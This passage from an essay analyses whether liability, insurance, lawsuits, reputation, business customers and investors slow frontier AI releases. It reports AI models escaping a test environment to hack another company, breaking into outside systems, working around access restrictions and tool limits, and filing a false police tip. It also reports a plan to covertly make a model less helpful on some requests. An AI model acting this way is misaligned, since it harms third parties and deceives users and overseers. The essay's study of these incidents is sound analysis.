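Strict liability is a simpler reform, because victims would not have to show what a careful developer would have done. It would also affect how widely a company deploys a model, because each extra user adds to the damages it expects to pay. Under negligence, a developer that has taken reasonable care pays nothing, however many users it has. But under strict liability, a company with too few assets to cover the damages may take less care than under negligence, as in the table, and full liability can make a company wait too long to release a model, as in Choi and colleagues' model.

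The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This would cover cases like the July hack, where the injured company was not a customer. It does not seem to cover a deliberate attack by a user, since the user intended the result. It also would not make developers any more able to pay damages.

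Nuclear law already goes further on both points. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' security was inadequate. US law combines this liability with insurance and a cap, which compensates victims quickly but leaves them or taxpayers to cover any losses above the cap.

### When an insurer acts as a private regulator

Compulsory insurance could solve the judgment-proof problem for harms an insurer can afford to cover. Suppose a law requires the developer with $15 million to insure against the full $100 million. If the insurer can verify safety reviews, it will charge about $10 million for an unreviewed model, $5 million after one review and $3 million after two. The developer then has the same reason to buy two reviews as a company that could pay the damages itself.

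If the insurer can't verify the reviews, it charges the same premium whether or not the developer does them, so the developer saves money by skipping them. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people with insurance take less care because someone else pays for the accident. Insurers limit it by inspecting customers, setting conditions, making customers pay part of each loss and refusing claims from those who broke the conditions. In effect, the insurer writes and enforces a private safety code. It could slow a release by refusing to cover a model until the developer finishes a test.

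In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance firm, asks when this private regulation outweighs moral hazard. Trout finds it most promising for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than customers, because ordinary competition already punishes bad products. But Trout also describes how insurers have failed in other industries. Some charged too little in order to win customers, and some encouraged customers to comply superficially or conceal information that could help a plaintiff.

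Trout therefore rejects a broad requirement that developers buy any policy they like, and proposes a narrow one for catastrophic risks, with a single specialized insurer covering the few large developers. This insurer would have no rivals pressuring it to lower its standards. Developers could not rely on pure captives, which are insurers that a company sets up to insure only itself. Ideally the single insurer would be a mutual, owned by the developers, who would share one another's losses and so want one another to be careful. But the owners would all save money if the mutual set weak standards for everyone, as long as none of them expected a catastrophe soon.

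Existing insurers have been moving away from covering AI risks. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. An exclusion leaves the business legally responsible but uninsured for those claims, so a wealthy company has more reason to be careful than before. For a company that couldn't pay the claims anyway, an exclusion mainly means that no insurer will inspect its work.

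Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warns investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a large enough catastrophe. The size of the losses from a $16 trillion pandemic supports the warning. An insurance mandate could therefore require coverage only up to the amount insurers can provide, and the developer would again have little to lose from damage above that amount.

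### Have lawsuits delayed a frontier model?

OpenAI's decisions in September 2026 come closest to a case of a legal threat slowing a release. On Friday, September 25, the company announced that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The following Monday, it canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns researchers had raised during internal testing. The same day, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent oversight (Wheatley, 2026, *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models*, which gives these dates). The motion came after the pause, so it could not have caused it. Florida's underlying lawsuit was already almost four months old and could have contributed, but OpenAI gave safety as its reason.

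Florida's motion is part of a newer type of case, in which plaintiffs ask for an order to stop instead of money. Its lawyers pointed out that OpenAI's leaders had called for limits themselves. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes the lawyers as writing, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." In October, eight more states sued OpenAI over harm to users. They want financial penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

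In the broadest case, filed on November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco and asked a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models. The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, the rule against endangering the public's health or enjoyment. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful, including AI that improves itself and the deployment of systems that hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. Much of their evidence consists of warnings by the companies' executives. The nonprofits also say they had to divert money and staff from other work to respond to the threat, presumably to show that they suffered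 a loss and have a right to sue.

Unlike damages, an order to stop could come before the harm, would not depend on what a company can pay, and would not require anyone to trace an injury to one model. But a judge would have to decide that a risk experts still dispute is already unlawful, and then supervise highly complex engineering. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, and no court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims. Developers can also be sued for being too cautious together. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

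The visible effect of liability has therefore been on consumer chatbots, where it has helped push companies to restrict children's access and add safeguards, usually after someone had died. These cases involve an identifiable victim, a record of the conversations and damages that a large company can pay. Lawyers may also have delayed frontier releases without the public knowing.

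## Does concern for reputation make companies hold models back?

A company can lose customers over a bad product long before a court decides who was at fault. Reputation can also matter where nobody can sue, because people may avoid a company that has harmed strangers. Google kept a chatbot from the general public partly out of concern for its reputation, but it announced a rival to ChatGPT within ten weeks of that product's launch. In the best-known cases since then, bad publicity led companies to make corrections after a release rather than delay it. The clearest exception is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations.

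### Who has more to lose

The more users, staff, share value and political goodwill a developer could lose in a scandal, the stronger its reason to delay a release. Suppose two companies have similar chatbots, each with a 5% chance of causing a scandal if released now and a 2% chance after two months of testing. Waiting would cost either company $100 million in sales. A scandal would cost the first company $20 billion, mostly in its older businesses, so testing saves it an expected $600 million and it waits. The second company is a start-up that could lose only $1 billion. Testing would save it an expected $30 million, so it releases at once.

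The start-up behaves like a judgment-proof company, since it has no reputation to lose yet. But unlike a lawsuit, a scandal requires no proof of fault, and the damage to a company's reputation may have little to do with how much harm its model did. That damage depends on whether people hear about the failure, care about it and connect it with the company. An absurd picture that anyone can share may hurt a developer more than a gradual rise in fraud that nobody can trace to one model.

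### Google's chatbot before and after ChatGPT

Google announced LaMDA, a conversational language model, in May 2021. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, Google had offered the public only limited demonstrations of LaMDA. At a staff meeting that December, employees asked whether Google had missed its chance. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reports that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, said the company had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk". They worried about answers that sounded right but were badly wrong. According to Gizmodo, they also argued that start-ups had less to lose from such mistakes.

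The executives' explanation is fairly good evidence that concern for reputation slowed Google down, because they gave it to their own staff at the time. But they were answering employees who feared that Google had fallen behind, and it was more comfortable to say the company was being careful than to admit it had been slow. Google also had another commercial reason to hesitate, since a chatbot that answers questions directly could lead fewer people to click on search advertisements.

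Whatever its motives, Google did not remain cautious. By early 2023 it was testing several products in response to ChatGPT, including a search page that could answer questions, according to internal documents seen by CNBC. On February 6 Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, and gave it to trusted testers.

Promotional material for Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside our solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by more than 7% on February 8, and the company lost about $100 billion in market value. *RealHarm* (2025), a review of failures in applications built on language models, cites this loss as its most significant example of financial damage.

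Some of the fall in Google's shares probably reflected a fear that the company was losing its lead in search, rather than the error itself, because Microsoft had shown a version of Bing that used OpenAI's technology the day before. If so, the lesson for Google's managers was to hurry, and their staff drew a similar one. Mollman (2023) reports that at a meeting in early March, after what employees considered a "demoralizing" demonstration, they pressed Pichai for the company's plan. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on March 21, less than six weeks after the shares fell, and labeled it an experiment.

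### Gemini's pictures and a flattering ChatGPT

In February 2024, Google let users of Gemini, Bard's successor, create pictures of people. Users soon posted historically inaccurate results, such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google had tried to make the tool show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. It turned the feature off on February 22, about three weeks after launch, and did not bring it back until late August, starting with paying customers.

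Concern for reputation therefore did not delay the first release, but it seems to have delayed the second by about six months, a long time to withhold a feature that competitors were offering. Google could accept the delay partly because it was still selling the rest of Gemini.

OpenAI corrected its own mistake much faster. On April 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time. The new version praised almost anything users told it, including bad ideas and delusions. After users mocked the flattery and warned that it could be dangerous, OpenAI began restoring the old version on April 28.

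In its own account, published that May, OpenAI said some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. The company went ahead with the update because the standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Users had given higher ratings to the fault that later embarrassed the company. OpenAI then said it would treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when other measurements looked good. If it has kept to that, the embarrassment may have delayed later updates that outsiders never heard about.

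*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes the same order of events at other companies. The robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot after releasing it. These changes followed pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

### How share prices react to AI failures

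Economists measure the cost of bad news with event studies. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) describes the usual method. The researcher estimates how a company's shares normally move with its industry and the wider market, then predicts how they would have moved that day without the news. The abnormal return is the actual change minus the predicted change. If a share normally moves 1.2% for each 1% move in the market, and the market falls 1%, the share should fall 1.2%. If it falls 5% instead, its abnormal return is −3.8%.

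Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, applied this method to 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. Share prices fell on average, and fell more after recent failures than older ones. They fell most after failures of accuracy, followed by safety, privacy and fairness. We'd expect that order if investors care mainly about lost sales, since customers notice wrong answers themselves, while unfair treatment often hurts somebody else.

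Small companies suffered larger percentage falls than big ones. This complicates the argument of Google's executives, because Google had more dollars to lose than a start-up but perhaps a smaller share of its value. Managers who care about their company's survival should be more careful at a small company, unless it has so little to lose that they gamble.

A second study, *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024), found a much larger effect, an average abnormal loss of 21.04% after AI incidents, but its sample was only five US companies. One company losing 80% and four losing about 6% each would produce nearly the same average.

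Research on hacking gives another reason for doubt. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Marechal, Celeny and colleagues studied reported incidents from 2012 to 2022 and found no statistically significant effect across the market after correcting for two problems. Share prices become more variable around an incident, and the returns of different companies tend to move together. Either pattern can produce false positives in ordinary tests. The effects found for AI failures might shrink under the same corrections.

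Allmendinger and colleagues cite work by Jiang and others showing that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. Disclosing many risks may therefore protect a company's share price without making its product safer.

Investors might instead treat AI risk as a general danger and demand higher returns for holding shares exposed to it. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) tested this with 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025, sorted into four kinds of risk: misinformation, privacy and security, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Only news about misinformation had a consistent relationship with returns, and that news was largely about policy and regulation.

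None of these studies measures whether a company delayed a release because it feared its share price would fall. They also provide little evidence about the companies of most interest here, because OpenAI was still privately owned and Anthropic's shares began trading only in November 2026.

### Why did Anthropic limit Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not offer it to the public. Instead, it gave the model to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes this as a way to reduce the risks of broad access. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

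The company's stated reason was that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at two parts of a cyberattack, finding vulnerabilities (weaknesses in a program's code) and writing exploits (code that uses a weakness to crash the program or take control of it). If defenders get such a model first, they can repair their software before attackers get one too.

Some observers suspected that Anthropic was running a publicity campaign for Mythos. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that outsiders could not test, and accused it of generating hype. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin, whose podcast had presented the model as a serious danger, was "50/50" on whether people had exaggerated its abilities.

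In June 2026, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the research group Epoch AI, examined the public evidence by combining about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index, which mostly measured skill at writing exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already available, was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

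Some sceptics had reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good. Epoch AI explains that some tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while others were so easy that both models scored near the maximum. The UK government's AI Security Institute also found a large improvement in simulated multi-step attacks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*).

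The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. At 21 large organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organizations may have found more flaws because they searched harder. Earlier models were also already good at finding vulnerabilities. When the maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

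Epoch AI concluded that the danger from Anthropic's model was not just hype. Wide access to such a model would probably force companies to fix their software much faster to prevent a surge in attacks. This undermines the claim that Anthropic invented the danger for publicity, but publicity may still have been one of its motives. Holding a model back can improve a company's reputation, just as a scandal can damage it, and safety is a selling point with some business customers. If the benefit is large enough, a company may also advertise restraint that requires little sacrifice.

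A shortage of computing power is harder to rule out. Large models are expensive to run, so a developer that could not serve everyone might limit access and call the limit a precaution. Anthropic spent far more on computing for research than on serving customers, so it could have moved some of that computing power to customers, but this would have slowed its research, which it might have wanted to avoid. The safeguards on Fable 5 are better evidence against a shortage as the explanation, because a company that was only short of chips could have raised its prices or limited each customer's use, and would not have needed to divert particular requests.

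Most plausibly, Anthropic limited access mainly because it thought the model was dangerous, though doing so also helped protect its reputation and perhaps conserve its supply of chips. The public could easily have blamed Anthropic for a wave of attacks made with a model named Claude. But its managers may also have wanted to prevent the harm such attacks would do, and either motive would have led them to limit access.

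### When a company reports its own accident

Concern for reputation can slow deployment only if outsiders learn about failures. The company often learns about them first and may not want to disclose them.

Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* on October 9, 2026. It described four kinds of model behavior on real computer systems: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, working around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on one of the model's own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had briefed the White House. It withheld the organizations' names and some details, partly at their request and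 partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

On July 18, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The tip read, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the company told the police on October 7, 81 days later and two days before it published its report. The police complained publicly that they had not heard about it for months, according to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026).

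Anthropic's delay in calling the police about the false homicide tip seems to have come mostly from slow detection rather than a wish to protect its name. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays reports that the company did not discover the tip for more than two months. At most about three weeks then passed before it called the police.

The episode shows why a company might prefer silence. The tip does not seem to have diverted any police resources, and the public might never have heard of it without Anthropic's admission. Most of the damage to the company's reputation came from disclosing the incident. A developer that expects such damage has a reason to report fewer incidents, or to search its records less thoroughly for them.

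Anthropic's earlier searches show that what a company finds depends on how thoroughly it looks. In July it examined about 141,000 test sessions and found three in which Claude had broken into other organizations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of records containing a fourth case. Staff found the missing records in August while preparing files requested by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

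Companies rarely report AI incidents to their investors. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the securities filings of the listed companies involved, and only 33 (1.7%) appeared there. This doesn't prove concealment. US law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one bad answer from a chatbot is trivial to a company the size of Alphabet. The count also leaves out blog posts like Anthropic's.

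The kinds of risk the filings mention are a better clue. The filings covered the relevant kind of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Companies seem to count a harm as a risk to themselves mainly when somebody can make them pay for it.

### One company's accident, every company's reputation

OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 after escaping from a test environment. Just over a week after OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic announced the three cases it had found in its own records. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic as the second major AI laboratory to make such a disclosure that month. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) linked both companies' incidents to a debate about how the government should respond to the latest models. Most readers and politicians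 can't judge which developer has better controls, so they treat one company's accident as information about all of them. New rules would also apply to careful and careless companies alike.

Suppose there are five equally large developers, and a scandal at any one of them costs the industry $10 billion, divided equally. One developer could spend $300 million on precautions that reduce its chance of a scandal by ten percentage points. This would save the industry an expected $1 billion, but the developer's share of the savings would be only $200 million, so it does not spend the money. Economists call this free-riding, because each company benefits from the others' precautions and would rather not pay for its own.

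The other four companies would gain $800 million from the fifth's precautions, so they have a reason to police it. They could inspect it, publicize its faults or ask the government for common rules. But if an inspection costs $50 million, each of the four would prefer that another company pay for it.

Free-riding is less of a problem when the public can tell the companies apart. If the developer at fault bore $6 billion of the loss and the others $1 billion each, the same precautions would save it $600 million, and it would pay for them. In the study of five financial companies, their industry lost only 0.13% of its value over three days, far less than the companies did. But an industry is worth much more than one company. If it were worth 100 times as much, its loss would equal 13% of the company's value. Rivals can also gain customers from an accident, which gives them less reason to help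 prevent it.

Other industries have had mixed results with policing themselves. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, US nuclear operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, and their shared insurer uses the institute's ratings to set premiums. Chemical companies adopted a voluntary code after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that American companies that signed the code had reduced their pollution no faster than those that had not. The code had no penalties at the time, so a company could benefit from its reputation without following it.

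AI developers' arrangements look more like the chemical code. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety practices, but the forum can't stop a member from releasing a model. Giving it that power could create legal trouble, since developers already face a lawsuit alleging that they illegally agreed to slow down.

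## Do business customers' demands for reliability slow releases?

Many business customers test a model before they rely on it, so they can object to a fault before it harms anyone. Developers have good reason to listen, because businesses supply most of Anthropic's revenue and about half of OpenAI's. But buyers' demands seem to have affected who can use frontier models, and on what terms, more than when developers release them. Buyers also care mainly about faults that hurt them, and in 2026 they pushed Anthropic to loosen a safeguard meant partly to protect other people.

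### How much money is at stake

孙 (2026) reports in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* that OpenAI's business revenue doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, while its consumer revenue grew by 20%. Total revenue rose from about $6.7 billion to $10 billion, so those growth rates imply that business revenue rose from roughly $2.5 billion to $4.9 billion.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures aren't fully comparable. Anthropic counts what its cloud partners sell to customers as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some partners' sales, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026).

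The buyers include some of the most heavily regulated companies in the world. When Anthropic redesigned its data rules in 2026, it consulted a quarter of the 100 largest US companies and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

### What a buyer asks for

A business customer's demand for reliability can delay its own use of a model without delaying the release. Suppose a health insurer wants a model to draft replies to people who dispute a refused claim. It might test the model on 2,000 old disputes and compare the drafts with what its staff wrote. If 60 drafts misstate the policy, the insurer will wait or have an employee check every letter. The developer doesn't have to wait, because other customers can start using the model immediately. The errors would delay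 the release only if several large buyers found them in a trial before launch.

The contract may also make the buyer responsible for checking accuracy. One Anthropic contract makes the customer responsible for judging whether the model's output suits the customer's purpose. The customer must also warn its users not to rely on factual claims without checking them.

The insurer will want the service to stay up. A promise of 99.9% uptime allows about 43 minutes of outages in a 30-day month, and a developer that is short of computing power may have to offer a new model to fewer customers to keep that promise. Otherwise, uptime is mostly handled through the contract, which can provide for a partial refund after an outage. A refund clause could not have kept Claude Fable 5 running in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to it. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s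 Safety Superpower* quotes the company as saying that it had to disable the model for everyone to comply. Anthropic's older models kept working, so customers who had one as a backup could carry on.

A buyer may also ask the developer to cover legal claims over the model's output. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised in 2023 to do this for copyright claims, and they kept releasing new models. The promise gives a developer some reason to filter out copied text, but in practice its main effect has been an added contract clause.

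Finally, the insurer will want notice before the model changes, because a new version may write letters differently from the one it tested. A developer can meet this demand by running the old version alongside the new one, which delays the old model's retirement but not the new model's release.

Anthropic had a problem with predictability when it launched Fable 5. The company said it would make the model less helpful with requests about building frontier language models, without telling users when this happened, and expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. According to Stratechery, Anthropic soon changed the policy so that the model openly passes such requests to an older model.

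Data protection is the demand most likely to keep a customer away if it isn't met. A hospital or law firm, for example, may be unable to use a model legally if the developer stores what the customer's staff type.

### A reliable model can still be dangerous

A reliable model consistently does what its buyer expects, while a safe model also avoids harming other people. Reliability and safety overlap when a fault hurts both the buyer and others, as when an AI office assistant leaks a hospital's patient list.

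A model can meet its buyer's demands for reliability and still harm other people. A debt collector might be satisfied with a model that never leaks a file or gets a date wrong, but writes letters so frightening that people pay debts they don't owe. A model that is very good at finding software flaws is valuable to a bank's security team, and just as valuable to a thief who has stolen the team's password. On the other hand, a model that adds up one invoice in fifty incorrectly is useless to an accountant but may be no threat to anyone outside the firm.

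Suppose an AI model has a fault that costs its buyer $10,000 a year and costs strangers $1 million, and a rival model without the fault is $50,000 a year more expensive. A buyer that considers only its own costs will keep the faulty model, even though switching would prevent far more harm than it cost. The buyer might switch if the strangers could sue it or if a scandal would drive away its customers, and some buyers would pay extra on principle. Otherwise, customer demand gives the developer no incentive to fix the fault.

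### Why competing customers may pay for more safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market where one company (the "upstream provider") builds a language model and several competing companies (the "downstream firms") use it in their products. In one example, the downstream firms are travel agencies whose chatbots may give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

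The provider first decides how much to spend on making the model safer. It then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms decide how much extra safety training to do themselves, and finally how much to sell. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where k is the amount of data the firm uses for its own safety training and n is the amount the provider uses. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's data fits the firm's task less well than the firm's own. Accidents cost more when b is higher, and fall faster with extra data when β is higher. The remaining cost, a, is what the firm would pay even with perfect training.

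A travel agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking bookings from other agencies. The agency gains from those bookings, but the industry as a whole doesn't, so competing firms spend more on safety than would maximize their joint profit. With five firms selling similar products (0.8 on Tsoy's scale, where 1 means identical) and β = 1, the formulas imply that each firm aims for about 1.9 times as much safety training as would be best for the industry's profits. That is also about 9% more than would be best for the companies and their customers together, if we ignore any harm from accidents that the companies don't pay for.

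In Tsoy's model, though, each firm does less safety training as the number of firms grows, because each extra rival also reduces the sales that a firm would protect by preventing accidents.

### Why the provider may spend too little

The provider's safety work helps every customer at once, but the provider collects only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose ten travel agencies each need safer chatbots. Each could do the safety training itself for $800,000, or the provider could do it once for all of them for $6 million. The provider's work would save the agencies $8 million. If negotiations give the provider half of that, it earns $4 million for work that costs $6 million, so it leaves the training to the agencies.

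All ten agencies would be better off if they all paid the provider in full, but each negotiates separately and would rather let the other nine pay. If the provider charges a flat fee and captures half the savings, and ρ = 0.5, it uses only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry.

Travelers are no worse off in this example, because the agencies do the training themselves. The only loss is the $2 million the industry wastes. Tsoy's formulas give the same result whenever firms still add their own safety training. The provider's low spending is more worrying for faults that customers can't fix, such as a model that will help strangers plan an attack.

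According to Tsoy, moving part of the firms' existing liability to the provider also changes neither side's spending on safety, because the provider charges a higher fee in return. If this is right, a developer's promise to cover legal claims against its customers would do little for safety unless it also made somebody pay for harm that nobody had been paying for.

The model covers everyday errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, but not catastrophes. It also doesn't include a release date, so it can't show whether a provider that spends more on safety launches later. With several providers, Tsoy expects similar results as long as customers find it hard to switch. If switching were effortless, providers would cut prices until they earned nothing from serving customers and left the market.

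### The safeguard that customers rejected

Tsoy assumes that extra safety work never makes a model less useful to its buyers. That may be true of training a chatbot to give better advice, but not of Anthropic's data rule for Fable 5. When Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, it began keeping business customers' conversations for 30 days. Anthropic says the rule affected only customers who had previously arranged for the company to keep nothing.

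Anthropic wanted the records because an attacker can spread an attack over many harmless-looking requests. OpenAI described the same problem to Axios (*OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Someone might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A program that checks each conversation separately and then deletes it could miss the connection.

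*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's data retention requirement prevented banks, health-care providers and law firms from adopting the new models, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, also declined because it did not want to expose its private test questions.

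Anthropic had warned in an August risk report, quoted by Axios, that the rule could "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". OpenAI did not follow, and on August 19 it announced that it was testing a way to detect misuse without keeping business customers' data. A day later, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let customers store the records themselves. Anthropic had been working on this with more than 100 customers for months, so OpenAI's announcement can't have prompted the plan, though it may have led Anthropic to announce it sooner.

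Under Anthropic's new system, the records stay in the customer's cloud storage. Anthropic's software scans them for signs of misuse and sends any alerts to the customer, without review by Anthropic's employees. This should work well if a criminal has stolen a bank's password, because the bank wants to catch the criminal. It would work badly if the customer were the attacker, because the attacker would receive the warning.

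The new system was due in stages from autumn 2026. In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without Anthropic keeping any of their data, even though it had called the 30-day rule "essential" for detecting attacks spread over several requests. Commercial pressure sped up deployment to those customers, because it gave more companies access with one less safeguard. The finished system may recover most of the lost protection, in which case the customers' objections will have led to a better design. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published an independent audit of its system.

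### Does safety sell?

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, argued in late 2025 that the market would reward safe AI, and compared the company's openness about its models' failures to a carmaker publishing crash tests. The comparison is apt, but it weakens her argument, because crash tests mostly measure what happens to people inside the car, and buyers will pay more readily to protect those people than to protect pedestrians.

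The customers quoted in Anthropic's announcement of its new data system fit this pattern. Wells Fargo welcomed keeping control of its logs, and most of the others welcomed keeping custody of their data. Companies rarely let a supplier publish their complaints, so these statements are weak evidence of what customers think overall. But they do suggest that customers' control over their own data is the easiest kind of safety to sell.

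Stratechery is more cynical, arguing that Anthropic's safety policies tend to be good for its business. Conversations with customers are valuable for training, and Stratechery predicted that Anthropic would eventually train on the stored data if the rule didn't drive away many customers. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. It also let customers hold the records, which is evidence against the theory that it mainly wanted the data, but it did so only after customers objected.

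According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that its dispute with the Pentagon over restrictions on military uses could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

### Do customers want the newest model or a stable one?

OpenAI's business revenue doubled in the third quarter of 2026. In a second-quarter report, PitchBook (2026) had put OpenAI's share of business spending on language models at 27%, behind Anthropic's 40%. This growth seems to show that a developer with an impressive new model can win a lot of business within a few months, which would be unlikely if buyers mainly wanted stability.

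New models were only part of the reason for OpenAI's third-quarter revenue growth. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 4, less than four weeks before the quarter ended, and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol on the quarter's last day, according to 孙. Its revenue had already risen 20% in July, before either release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) also attributes the growth to aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on AI agents, which carry out tasks for customers. OpenAI's finance chief told shareholders that business customers had begun "focusing on cost per unit of intelligence", The Next Web reports. Customers who switch for a lower price don't necessarily want new models released sooner.

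It isn't clear that many customers left Anthropic, either. Its revenue grew by roughly $5.4 billion in the same quarter, while OpenAI's business revenue grew about $2.5 billion. The difference in accounting exaggerates Anthropic's lead, but businesses were spending more with both companies. Many may have added a second supplier without dropping the first.

Still, customers could have left. According to Kahn, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come in June 2026, less than the roughly $17 billion it earned in the following three months. It has been offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years. Such contracts could reduce the pressure to match every rival's launch, because a customer that has promised to pay is less likely to leave over a few weeks' delay. They could also weaken the customer's threat to leave after an accident.

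A business customer may want both new and stable models. An insurer's programmers might switch to a new model on the day it comes out, while its claims department keeps the version it has already tested. If the AI developer can afford to run both, it has reason to release the new model quickly and keep the old one available.

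## Do investors, revenue needs and computing commitments push companies to release?

Investors lose money if a developer causes a scandal or falls behind its rivals, so they could push it to delay a release or to hurry one. On the whole they have pressed harder for growth than for caution, though they have accepted some delays. Anthropic's computing contracts make waiting more expensive, but the company has enough cash to hold a model back for many months. If investors became more cautious about AI spending, they would probably slow the construction of data centers more than the release of finished models.

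### How investors could slow a release

An investor who thinks a company is reckless can withhold funding or sell its shares. Selling lowers the share price, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and pay staff in shares. Investors can also sue a company that hid a known danger from them.

An investor who owns shares in only one developer has much the same incentives as the developer. They lose money if an accident drives away customers, but not if third parties bear the harm, and they can't lose more than they invested.

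A fund that owns part of every large company also owns part of the companies that a release could harm. Suppose that releasing a model a month early would raise one listed developer's value by $2 billion, with $1.5 billion of that coming at the expense of a listed rival. The early release would also do an expected $1 billion of damage to other listed companies, such as banks that hackers use the model to attack. The developer's shareholders would gain $2 billion, but a fund that owns 5% of all these companies would lose $25 million, so it should want the developer to wait.

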